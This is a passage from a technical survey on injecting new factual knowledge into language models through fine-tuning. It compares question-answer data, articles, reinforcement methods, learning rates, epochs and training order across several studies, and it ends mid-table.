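Even when the question-answer pairs cover every fact, the problem of extraction remains. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied it in *FineTuneBench*, using the commercial fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Google. They trained three OpenAI models on question-answer pairs, one per fact, for up to 30 epochs. One set of pairs came from Associated Press articles from September 2024, and another described invented people with random names. Two further sets changed things the models already knew, in medical guidelines and in the function names of a popular programming library.

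The table gives the percentage of right answers at the best number of epochs for each test.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, training questions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| News, reworded questions | 98 | 66 | 56 |
| News, same question with a future date | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Invented people, training questions | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| Invented people, reworded questions | 89 | 35 | 19 |
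| Medical guidelines, training questions | 96 | 60 | 72 |
| Medical guidelines, patient cases | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Changed function names, training questions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Changed function names, coding tasks | 18 | 6 | 6 |

The three models memorised nearly all the pairs about new facts. On reworded questions, they averaged 73% for the news and 48% for the invented people. In the news test, Wu and colleagues also changed the general instructions given with the question, which may account for some of the drop.

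The question in the row with a future date came from a training pair that gave the temperature at the start of a baseball game on 8 September 2024 as 103 degrees. With the year changed to a future one, the model should have declined to answer, but it still said 103 degrees. It could fit the training pair while ignoring the year, because the data included no other game at that stadium with a different temperature. Presumably no training pair had a refusal as its target either, which could also have taught the models to answer every question. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, examines whether training on unknown facts encourages invented answers more generally.

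The models did even worse on questions that needed a further step. After learning a person's weight, they had to say whether it was above a certain figure, or which of two people was heavier. Scores on these questions changed by at most nine points, and for some models they fell. The function names probably gave the most trouble because a model has to use the new name in working code while still remembering the old one.

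Wu and colleagues also tried other formats on the news facts. They trained on statements with the answer masked, and on plain statements as the model's reply, with and without an instruction to learn them. All did worse than direct questions and answers. Masked statements did best, at 40% on the original questions and 25% on the reworded ones.

Google's Gemini 1.5 models learned almost nothing through the same procedure, reproducing at most 6% of the pairs about new facts. Wu and colleagues suspect that the service's training was too weak to overcome the models' habit of refusing. The amount of training is probably part of the explanation, since researchers at Google and Berkeley taught the same models new facts with far more training.

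Reworded questions also improved more slowly than the training questions. The OpenAI models had memorised the pairs after 10 to 20 epochs but kept improving on new wordings up to 30. This makes some sense, because a model can answer correctly while giving the right answer a probability well below 1, and the loss continues to update the model until that probability is close to 1. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) measures this delay. The researchers fine-tune a model on only the facts needed for one question, again computing the loss on the answers alone, and record the epoch at which the model can answer that question.

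### Question data compared with other formats

*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) is the most extensive study of training formats. It used LoRA to fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fine-tuning on a few hundred conversations taught Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in any of ten tones, and another model matched the responses to the right tones 96.3% of the time. But when Gemini 1.5 Pro was trained for 40 epochs on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, it answered only 11% of the questions about them correctly.

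These two runs differ in many ways, so Zhao and colleagues varied the differences one by one in a large grid. They took real people, animals, companies and other subjects from short Wikipedia articles, created a fictional counterpart for each, and added personas for the model to adopt, such as a park ranger. For every subject they invented three types of facts: numbers, categories and emotions. Each training set contained 20, 200 or 4,000 facts and was written in one of five formats: direct question-answer pairs, longer conversations that include a question, role-play in which the model answers as the subject, articles, or reasoning problems that use a fact in an intermediate step.

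Zhao and colleagues then gave each trained model six tests. Three asked for the fact, one directly, one in conversation and one through role-play. Two gave the model an article and asked it to fill in a missing sentence or finish an incomplete one. The last required reasoning with the fact, for instance to work out how many miles the ranger would cover by walking half the trails he knows. The researchers kept only test questions that a model could answer with the relevant facts in its prompt.

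The researchers' total of nearly 4,000 experiments for the whole grid counts each test of a model as one experiment. They built about 350 datasets, trained nearly 700 models on them, and ran the six tests on each model. For the small training sets, they repeated most combinations ten times with different subjects and facts. They ran the larger sets only once each, and only on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

All formats had the same budget of about 200,000 characters for 20 facts, enough for roughly 777 question-answer pairs (39 per fact) or about 100 articles. Over 100 epochs, the model saw almost 3,900 question-answer examples per fact, compared with at most 30 in *FineTuneBench*.

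Models trained on question-answer pairs did best overall, and the highest scores in the grid came from models both trained and tested on questions. Training on a format that resembled the test usually helped, but articles were an exception. Models trained on articles did worse than models trained on question-answer pairs even on the two tests that asked the model to complete an article, and they did especially badly on direct questions.

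Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have trouble recalling a fact from the middle of a memorised text. Their examples support this. One article about a plant gives its height, lifespan, seed count, germination rate and about ten other figures in a few sentences. A model can use the earlier figures to predict the next one, as the models in the biography experiments used the birth date to predict the employer. In a short question-answer pair, the figure comes almost directly after the subject's name.

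The grid does not, however, compare question-answer pairs with CPT, because its articles were target answers to prompts, such as a request to describe an encounter with the plant in the wild. The run on the full text of the 259 Wikipedia articles is closer to passage training. But Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on question-answer pairs about those articles, so there is no question-answer result to compare directly with the 11%. The 11% also came from long documents, one of them about 30,000 characters, and passage training has most trouble with facts that come late in a text.

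Numbers were harder to learn than categories in every comparison, and the gap was widest after training on articles. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but rarely came close to the correct number. One answered 912 when the right number of donors was 578. Zhao and colleagues have no convincing explanation. Whether a fact was about a real subject, a fictional one or a persona made little difference, so the fact that the model is learning about itself doesn't explain why a tone is easy to teach.

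Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, roughly along a power law, although the amount of data and the number of epochs rose too. A company's document collection can easily contain more than 4,000 facts, so results from small training sets may overstate the accuracy to expect there.

Models reasoned poorly with the new facts in all formats. They did best on reasoning tests after training on reasoning examples, but those examples made them worse at answering direct questions. A model could often state a fact when asked but still fail to use it as a step towards another answer.

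The grid probably makes question-answer data look somewhat better than it is. With 39 pairs per fact, a direct test question is likely to resemble one of the training questions, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. But the conversational test reduces this overlap, and question-answer data did well there too. Every training set was also designed to cover all of its facts, which avoids the problem Mecklenburg and colleagues found.

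### Rewarding answers instead of imitating them

Some researchers attribute the problem to the training method as well as the data. SFT teaches the model to reproduce one particular answer. An early alternative, which *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) calls prompt distillation, trains the model without the document in its prompt to match the probabilities it produces with the document there. The model therefore learns from the range of answers that are likely given the document, and this method clearly outperformed standard SFT.

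Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, go further and argue that imitation ties facts to the form of the training questions. They propose reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT on reasoning tasks. It is difficult to use for new facts, because a model that has never seen a fact will get every attempt wrong, leaving no correct answer to reinforce.

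Their method, GRIN, deals with this in three stages:

1. The model writes simple question-answer pairs from each sentence of the documents and trains on them with ordinary SFT.
2. With a whole document in its prompt, it writes more varied questions, some of which combine several facts. It also writes reference answers that first recall the relevant facts and then state the result.
3. For each of these questions, now without the document, the model writes eight answers of its own. The training program adds the reference answer to the group and scores all nine.

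Half of the maximum score depends on whether the answer contains the key word or phrase of the reference answer. The format and the overlap in wording account for a quarter each. The update then uses the advantage of each answer, which is its score minus the average of the group:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9} R_j.$$

The update for the reference answer is the SFT update multiplied by this advantage. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If all eight attempts are wrong, the reference answer has an advantage of 8/9, and the update pushes the model strongly towards it. If four attempts are right, they and the reference answer each have an advantage of 4/9, so the model also strengthens its own ways of stating the fact. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and training on that question stops, whereas SFT would keep pushing the model towards the exact wording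 of the reference.

Hou and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, with 776 documents whose contents it did not know. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about a single fact, questions about two to four separate facts, and questions that require inference.

| Training | Single fact | Several facts | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
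| Self-Tuning, the best supervised method tested | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| First two stages of GRIN, then SFT on the same questions | 27.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| GRIN without reference answers in the last stage | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GRIN | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 |
| None, with the document in the prompt | 76.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 |

Self-Tuning trains on documents together with varied material that the model generates from them. It did about as well as GRIN on single facts, but GRIN answered more than four times as many inference questions correctly. Without the reference answers, the model scored lower than it had before training.

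Part of GRIN's advantage might come from recalling facts before answering, which also helped GPT-2 answer questions about paragraphs it had memorised. But SFT on the same reference answers reached only 9.3% on inference, so this answer format alone does not explain the result. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to SFT, because Hou and colleagues deliberately accepted noisy questions in the second stage, expecting the noise to harm reinforcement learning less. SFT on these questions scored only about half as high as Self-Tuning on single facts.

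Hou and colleagues ran a second test with 252 documents that contradicted what the model had already learned, such as an article that lists Apple on a different stock exchange. GRIN averaged 43.7% across the three kinds of question, compared with 24.6% for Self-Tuning. The model gave its old answer in at least one of five samples for 24% of the single-fact questions after GRIN and 38% after Self-Tuning. Extra training did not eliminate the difference, as the supervised methods stopped improving after about 15 epochs, even when training continued to 50. GRIN's advantage was much smaller on Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, at 30.5% against 27.2%.

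The score with the document in the prompt is a low ceiling, because Qwen3-4B is weak at inference even when it can read the facts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a larger Google model, answered 95.2% of the inference questions with the document in its prompt. GRIN comes close to what this small model can do with the text in its prompt, but how it would compare on a stronger model is unknown. GRIN also needs more computation than SFT, since the model writes eight answers to every question on each pass. Hou and colleagues tested only one round of new documents.

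## Epochs and learning rate

A model can fail to learn a document if it trains too little, and it can forget what it knew before if it trains too much. Papers usually report the amount of training as a number of epochs, which means little on its own because two runs of ten epochs can differ a thousandfold in how many times they update the weights.

### How far the weights move

Training updates the weights once per batch, so the number of updates in an epoch is the number of examples divided by the batch size, rounded up. A collection of 117 documents in batches of 8 makes 14 full batches and one batch of 5, which gives 15 updates per epoch and 30 in two epochs. With batches of 32, two epochs give only 8 updates.

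How far an update moves a weight depends on the update rule as well as the learning rate. AdamW, the usual rule for language models, works as follows, leaving out a small term that pulls every weight towards zero:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is a weight after $t$ updates and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that point. The weight's gradient is how steeply the loss rises as the weight increases. $m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, $v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Because the gradient appears in both the numerator and the denominator, its size largely cancels out, and the fraction rarely falls far outside the range from −1 to 1. One update therefore moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, and a whole run moves it by at most roughly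 the sum of the learning rates over all updates. For 30 updates at a constant $3 \times 10^{-5}$, that sum is 0.0009. A weight whose gradients keep changing sign moves much less.

Once the model has almost memorised a text, the gradients are tiny, but AdamW scales them up, so the weights can keep moving after the loss has stopped falling.

Most runs also change the rate as they go. A warm-up raises it from near zero over the first updates, when the running averages rest on only a few batches and a full step could go badly wrong. A decay then lowers it, so that the last steps are small and the weights settle. Jiang and colleagues used no warm-up and lowered the rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its initial value $\eta_0$:

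$$\eta_t = \eta_0 \left[ 0.1 + 0.45 \left( 1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T} \right) \right],$$

where $T$ is the total number of updates. The average rate is then 55% of the initial one, and the limit for 30 updates falls from 0.0009 to about 0.0005. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, used a warm-up of 500 updates and then a straight-line decay to a tenth of the peak. That suits training on billions of tokens. A run of 30 updates with the same warm-up would end at 6% of the intended rate, so a small collection needs a warm-up measured as a share of the run.

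Question-answer pairs often get a lower learning rate than documents. With batches of 256 examples, Jiang and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for documents and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for pairs, because fewer tokens count in the loss for pairs. If every document were as long as the library notice, a batch would contain about 31,000 such tokens, compared with about 1,000 for pairs with four-token answers. The gradient is an average over these tokens, and its random error shrinks with the square root of their number, so thirty times fewer tokens make it about 5.5 times noisier. AdamW takes steps of about the same size however noisy the gradient is. A lower rate limits how far the noise moves the weights, and the sixfold cut is close to what this estimate suggests. The match is partly luck, since neighbouring tokens are not independent and Jiang and colleagues did not derive their rates this way.

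### Training until the perplexity nears 1

To see how the amount of training affects what a model learns, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on their film articles, varying the number of epochs in one series of runs and the learning rate in another. They measured the model's perplexity on the articles and the share of test questions it answered exactly. To see how much earlier knowledge the model kept, they also measured its score on Natural Questions, a 2019 question set based mainly on Wikipedia.

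Accuracy on the new questions kept rising as the perplexity approached 1. Jiang and colleagues conclude that learning facts requires driving down the loss on every token, whereas doing so when teaching a general skill leads to overfitting, in which the model fits the quirks of its training text and does worse on anything else. Among the runs that reached a perplexity of 1, those with more epochs or a higher learning rate usually answered more questions, but a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ was too high and caused overfitting. The gains came with a lower score on Natural Questions.

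Two models can predict the articles equally well and still differ in how many questions they answer. Jiang and colleagues suspect that harder training makes a model rely less on misleading patterns, such as the price of the roof in the library notice, but they did not test this.

Each point in these series comes from a separate run with its own learning rate decay. After five epochs, the learning rate is at 55% of its initial value in a ten-epoch run but has fallen to 10% in a five-epoch run. Accuracy five epochs into a longer run may therefore differ from accuracy at the end of a five-epoch run.

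The right number of epochs also depends on what the data are for. In the SFT stage, Jiang and colleagues found that more than one epoch usually lowered the score. Their question-answer pairs covered films that were not in the test, so the pairs taught the model how to answer but none of the tested facts. Wu and colleagues used pairs that contained the tested facts, and the OpenAI models needed 10 to 20 epochs to memorise them.

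### Recall that rises and falls

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) seems to contradict the film experiments. The researchers chose 50 people and 50 places and collected the main Wikipedia page for each, along with the pages that mention that person or place most. All 9,171 pages came from the published pretraining data of OLMo, an open model. The researchers then replaced every page with its January 2025 version, so the style and subjects were familiar to OLMo and only the content had changed.

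They trained three instruction-tuned models on these pages for ten epochs with LoRA. After every epoch they asked each model ten questions about each person or place and measured recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's answer. The table shows the average recall in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Epoch 2 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 8 | Epoch 10 | Perplexity, epochs 2 and 10 |
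|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 41 | 45 | 41 | 39 | 38 | 35 | 8.28, 7.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 11.66, 10.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 52 | 48 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 7.16, 5.56 |

Perplexity fell steadily in all three models. Mousavi and colleagues describe recall as unstable in all of them, but the averages support this best for OLMo, whose recall rose four points and then dropped below its starting level. The smallest model gained ten points and kept roughly all of them, and the largest learned almost nothing.

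Individual results changed more than the averages did. Mousavi and colleagues count a person or place as learned when recall on its questions reaches 60%. At each checkpoint in the table from epoch 4 on, the smallest model lost five or six of the 100 that it had known one epoch earlier, and learned others. They also report that models learned mainly about people and places that occur often in the pretraining data. This is less clear from the smallest model's averages, where recall rose by ten points for the frequent group and nine for the rarer one.

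Some attempts to stabilise the training helped a little. One added a penalty for drifting away from a reference model:

$$L = L_{\text{CPT}} + \lambda \, \text{KL}(M_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, M_t).$$

The KL term measures how far the next-token probabilities of the current model $M_t$ have moved from those of the reference, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. When the reference was the original model, OLMo kept its general skills but learned almost nothing. When the reference was the model from one epoch earlier, recall reached 49% at epoch 2, the best result for OLMo, then fell to 42% by epoch 10.

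Perplexity can fall without recall improving. In another experiment, Mousavi and colleagues marked names in the text with tags such as PERSON. After ten epochs, OLMo's perplexity was 4.45 with tags and 7.65 without, but recall with tags was 37%, about as low as without them. Tags are easy to predict, so they probably lowered the average loss without the model learning any more facts.

In the longest experiment, Llama 3.2 1B trained for 100 epochs on the 100 main pages alone. Recall peaked at 37% to 38% between epochs 3 and 5, then fell to between 20% and 23% and stayed there, while perplexity fell quickly and levelled off. The final recall was below the 30% the model scored before training, so it had lost answers it used to know as well as new ones. General skills also declined sharply within the first ten epochs.

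Mousavi and colleagues traced which internal connections in the same small model mattered most when it named a country's head of state. They found that after a single epoch, other connections had replaced many of the original ones. They think this constant rearrangement is why the model keeps learning and forgetting facts. This fits the results, but the evidence covers only one kind of fact, and the explanation does not account for why training on the film articles would be any different.

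### Why the two results differ

The two experiments differ in almost every setting.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Mousavi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base model | Instruction-tuned models |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA, in part of the attention layers |
| Text | Opening sections of 256 articles on new films | 9,171 pages, updated versions of known ones |
| Score before training | 9.5% | 30% to 52% |
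| Initial learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ for the Llama models, $10^{-5}$ for OLMo |
| Batch size | 256 | 2 |
| Perplexity after ten epochs | Close to 1 | 5.6 to 10.3 |
| Question-answer pairs mixed in | 64 | None |
| Scoring | Exact answer | Share of the right words |

The ten-epoch runs hardly seem to conflict when their perplexities are compared. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy improved until the perplexity was close to 1, but Mousavi and colleagues stopped training far above that. A model with a perplexity of 10 has not memorised the pages, so there is little reason to expect it to answer detailed questions about them.

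The collapse over 100 epochs is harder to reconcile, but part of it may come from what the score measures. Llama-2 knew almost nothing about the new films, so its test score mostly reflected new learning, and Natural Questions separately measured the loss of older knowledge. Mousavi and colleagues asked about famous people and places, which their models already partly knew, so their single score combines the facts a model gained with the ones it lost. If the film experiment had added its two scores together, it might also have shown a peak and a decline.

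The models may also have stopped answering questions directly, which Jiang and colleagues prevented with their 64 question-answer pairs. Mousavi and colleagues trained on plain pages only and limited each answer to 25 tokens. A model that had started to ramble could therefore score badly on facts it had retained.

The number of updates is another candidate. With a batch size of 256, ten epochs over 256 film articles take only 10 updates, or 20 if the extra pairs spilled into a second batch. That seems very few for bringing the perplexity close to 1, and the real number may have been higher. With a batch size of 2, ten epochs over 9,171 pages take more than 45,000 updates, and 100 epochs over 100 pages take more than 5,000, because the program split pages longer than 2,048 tokens into several examples. AdamW keeps changing the weights even after the loss has flattened, so thousands of further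 updates on the same few pages could do a lot of damage.

LoRA itself is probably not the cause. Öncel and colleagues found that it matched full training when the added matrices were wide enough and covered both the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Mousavi and colleagues trained only two kinds of attention matrix and left the feed-forward layers frozen. Some research suggests that models store facts mainly in the feed-forward layers, so freezing them could have made the facts harder to store.

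The size of the collection and the scoring method seem less important. The collapse happened on 100 pages, so a large collection cannot be the only cause. Jiang and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, which ranked their training methods in nearly the same order as exact-answer scoring did.

Neither group varied these settings one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The 100-epoch run also used only the smallest of the three models. The most useful test would repeat that run with a few question-answer pairs mixed in, train all layers, and score changed and unchanged facts separately. Both studies found that perplexity alone cannot identify the model that answers the most questions.

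### Different rates for facts and general skills

Öncel and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of learning rates. They trained Gemma-3-1B on about six billion tokens of educational web pages, all collected after the model's knowledge cutoff. They tested it on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions that a program generates from daily news, and on thirteen standard tests of general skills in science, common sense, arithmetic and reading.

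Their description mentions nine learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $3 \times 10^{-4}$, and their full results list eleven. The table shows five of them. The news scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and give each possible answer equal weight. Guessing yields about 0.5 on true-or-false questions and 0.25 on multiple-choice questions.

| Learning rate | Recent news, true or false | Recent news, multiple choice | All news questions | General skills |
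|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Recall of news was best at a learning rate near $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and general skills were best at a rate ten times higher. Öncel and colleagues suggest that large updates easily disturb precise facts, while reasoning skills are spread more widely through the weights and are harder to disrupt.

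Both optimal learning rates are uncertain. The first depends on the true-or-false questions. On multiple-choice questions about recent events alone, the best rate was $10^{-4}$. The second is the highest rate in the experiment, so the true optimum may be higher. It also depends on a few tests. At $3 \times 10^{-4}$, accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 43% to 86%, while accuracy on arithmetic fell from 55% to 47%. Since the training text was educational, the model may simply have learned more science.

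The best rate also varies between models. OLMo2-1B is about the same size as Gemma but did best at $10^{-6}$. At $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$, close to Gemma's best rate, it ended slightly below its starting score. Llama-3.2-1B ended below its starting score at all four rates that Öncel and colleagues tried. They recommend a rate of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for factual recall but also advise tuning it on held-out questions. Given the results for OLMo2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, tuning is safer than relying on the recommended rate.

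LoRA needed higher learning rates than full training. For Gemma, LoRA at rank 128 scored 0.52 on all news questions at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with 0.51 for full training at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, while rank 32 scored at most 0.49. In the same experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.534 on questions about recent events and full training scored 0.540, up from 0.484 before training. A rate that is too high for full training may so be right for LoRA. LoRA saved memory but took about as much time as full training.

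More passes over the text barely changed the scores. Gemma scored 0.52 after seven epochs and 0.51 after one. Two other models stopped improving within the first third of a run. The film experiment seems to show the opposite, but it used a different test. Only about 1% of the news questions came from articles in the training text, so the score measures how well a model keeps up with events in general, not whether it has stored a particular document. Many web pages report the same event, so one epoch already repeats the important facts. In a small collection that states each fact once, the model sees the fact again only in the next epoch.

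Öncel and colleagues also counted the answers that changed. Acquisition is the share of questions that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and forgetting is the share that went the other way. Both rose with the learning rate. Across 191 combinations of model, rate, data and LoRA settings, the best-fitting line was

$$\text{forgetting} = 0.60 \times \text{acquisition} + 0.025.$$

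On this line, a model that newly gets 20% of the questions right loses 14.5%, for a net gain of 5.5 points. A model that newly gets less than about 6% right loses more than it gains. Öncel and colleagues attribute the link between gains and losses to facts sharing the same weights. Guessing could also produce some of it, because a model unsure about a true-or-false question can switch between right and wrong without learning or forgetting anything. The gap between the shares gained and lost was widest at learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

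### Style settles before knowledge

A long run changes more than the facts a model knows, and other improvements may come sooner. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. Each model made a single pass through the text at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, with a warm-up over the first tenth of the run and a cosine decay. They saved 18 checkpoints and merged each with the original model to preserve the ability to follow instructions.

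They tested each checkpoint in two ways. Multiple-choice medical questions measured knowledge, and another language model compared the checkpoint's free-text answers with those of the original model and picked the better one. To compare the speed of the two, Doll and colleagues fitted a curve that rises quickly at first and then flattens out. In its standard form, the gain after $x$ tokens is

$$G(x) = G_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-x/\tau}\right),$$

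which reaches 90% of its final value at $x = \tau \ln 10$, or about $2.3\tau$. The median model reached this point after 1.7 billion tokens for the preference score and 3.5 billion for the multiple-choice questions.

The likely reason is that the judge's scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while its score for factual accuracy kept improving until the end. Doll and colleagues conclude that a model can sound like a medical expert before it has learned the medical facts. The evidence for the exact difference in speed is thin, because only six models had usable curves for both measures, and the statistical test gave $p = 0.06$. Still, anyone who stops training when the answers start to read well could easily stop too early.

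### How many exposures a fact needs

Each epoch covers every fact in the documents, but models learn some facts much faster than others, partly because the text states them more often. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles, and had each one paraphrased in many documents. They added these documents to the pretraining data of new models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters, so that a model saw a fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in a given language. Models that never saw a fact answered multiple-choice questions about it at chance level, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

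On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of exposures adds about the same amount of accuracy, so the first repetitions help most. Going from 20 to 100 exposures would add about 70% as much accuracy as going from 100 to 1,000, with 80 extra exposures instead of 900. However, Gaber and colleagues trained from scratch and worded every exposure differently. Ten epochs over one document repeat the same wording ten times, which may teach less than ten differently worded documents would.

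Reading a fact in one language also did little to help a model answer questions about it in another. For the smaller model trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in one language was worth about 0.9% of an exposure in the language of the question. For the larger model, it was worth 5.9%. A model trained on a company's English documents may therefore be unable to answer questions about them in Arabic.

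A model's partial knowledge of a fact before training matters too. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their identification codes, such as "ataxia" and HP:0001251. Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times, sampling its words at random according to their probabilities. If at least one of the 50 answers was right, they said the model had latent knowledge of the code, even if its most likely answer was wrong.

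Each term had five versions of the question, and the batch size was 32, so each epoch had 125 updates. At the start, the model gave the right code for 2.8% of the terms. By epoch 20, it had done so at least once for 71.9%.

| | With latent knowledge | Without latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average epochs until the first right answer | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Right at least once by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |
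| Fastest learning | 21.1% of codes per epoch, at epoch 2 | 9.7% of codes per epoch, at epoch 4 |

After adjusting for how often the terms and codes appear in medical literature, the model was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a code at any given point in training if it had latent knowledge of it. The advantage changed during training, so this ratio is an average over the whole run.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi recorded only the first right answer for each code, so their learning curve cannot fall, even if the model later forgot the code. The experiment therefore cannot show a rise and decline like the one Mousavi and colleagues reported. In a separate test on codes for gene functions, the model knew only a few codes beforehand, and it was more likely to forget the ones left out of the training data than the ones included in it.

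A fixed number of epochs is a compromise, because ten epochs may be far more than a half-known fact needs and too few for an unfamiliar one. Asking the model about each fact several times before training can show which facts are unfamiliar, so that those get more examples instead of every fact getting more epochs.

### When to stop

Since loss does not show which model answers best, the number of epochs has to come from questions. A workable procedure is as follows.

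1. Write two sets of held-out questions about facts that the training data state, worded differently from any training example. Use the first set to choose the settings and keep the second for the final score. The best of twenty checkpoints on one set of questions is partly the luckiest, so its score there will be too high.
2. Add a smaller set of questions about things the model knew before, including facts on related subjects that the new documents leave out. A single average that mixes old and new knowledge can hide a loss in one behind a gain in the other.
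3. Score the untrained model on all of these, first with the question alone and then with the right document in the prompt. The two scores give a floor and a rough ceiling.
4. Train at three or more learning rates, going higher for LoRA than for full training. Save the model and score it after every epoch. Read some of the answers too, because a sudden drop may mean that the model has stopped answering in the expected form, which a few question-answer pairs in the training data may fix.
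5. Continue for several epochs past the first decline, since recall can dip and recover. Small differences mean little. With 750 questions and an accuracy of 30%, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, and with 100 questions it is 4.6.
6. If the best epoch falls in the middle of a run, train again with a decay that ends there and compare the new model with the saved one. Score the better of the two on the second set of questions.

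## Combining passages and questions: does the order matter?

Training on passages covers every fact, but the model still can't answer questions about many of them. Training on questions covers only the facts that someone wrote questions about. Many methods therefore use both, and the order matters. With the same articles and questions, Llama-2 7B answered 30.3% of the test questions correctly after training in the usual order and 48.1% after training in the best order that Jiang and colleagues found.

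### Practice documents and target documents

These experiments use two sets of documents. The target documents contain the facts the model should learn. The model trains on their text, but questions about them appear only in the test. The practice documents are other texts, usually of the same kind, and the model trains on both their text and questions about them. In the library example, the closure notice would be the target, and the practice set might be a thousand notices from other libraries, each with questions and answers.

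The usual schedule trains the model on all the passages and then on the practice questions, so that it first stores the facts and then learns to answer from them. The reverse schedule starts with the practice questions, in the hope that the model will learn what kind of detail people ask about before it trains on the target passages. Mixing the passages and questions teaches the model to store facts and answer from them at the same time.

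Jiang and colleagues propose a schedule called pre-instruction-tuning (PIT), which trains the model on the practice questions mixed with the articles they are about, and only then on the target articles. Training therefore presents many facts both in an article and as an answer before it introduces the facts in the target articles.

They compared the schedules on their film articles, with 1,720 practice articles and 256 target articles. The table shows the percentage of exact answers to questions about the target articles.

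| Training, in order | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Target articles only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then practice questions (usual order) | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Everything mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions, then target articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Practice questions, then practice articles, then target articles | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| Practice questions and articles mixed, then target articles (PIT) | 45.4 | 62.7 |
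| Practice questions, then PIT (PIT++) | 48.1 | not reported |

For the smaller model, PIT++ closed about 62% of the gap between closed-book and open-book scores, up from 29% when training on the target articles alone. For the larger model, PIT closed about 75% of the gap, up from 40%.

### Why practice questions help

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to question-answer pairs being simpler than articles. A pair states one fact plainly, while a fact in an article often depends on earlier sentences. If a model has already learned from a pair who edited *Oppenheimer*, it can more easily understand the sentence in the article that names the editor but not the film. After many such examples, it should store the facts of new articles in a form it can use to answer questions.

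Control runs rule out some simpler explanations. Training on the practice articles without their questions, and then on the target articles, gave 26.9%, so the benefit does not come from extra text of the same kind. Training on the target articles and then on the practice questions, without the practice articles, gave 27.1%. Forgetting and training effort wasted on connecting words also did not explain the low score of the usual order.

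But practice questions alone are not enough either. Training on them directly before the target articles raised the smaller model's score by one point and the larger model's by eight. Training on the practice articles in between helped a little more, but it also made the smaller model forget, and its accuracy on the practice questions fell from almost perfect to 30%. Mixing the questions with the articles prevents this forgetting and raised the score from 32.5% to 45.4%, the largest improvement in the series.

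When articles and questions are mixed, it is unclear which the model learns from first, so Jiang and colleagues also controlled their order within the mixed stage. Each article and its questions appeared three times. In the grouped arrangement, all three appearances of the questions came either before or after all three appearances of the article. In the interleaved arrangement, the model went through the whole collection three times, with the questions before or after their article each time.

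| Arrangement | Questions before their article | Questions after their article |
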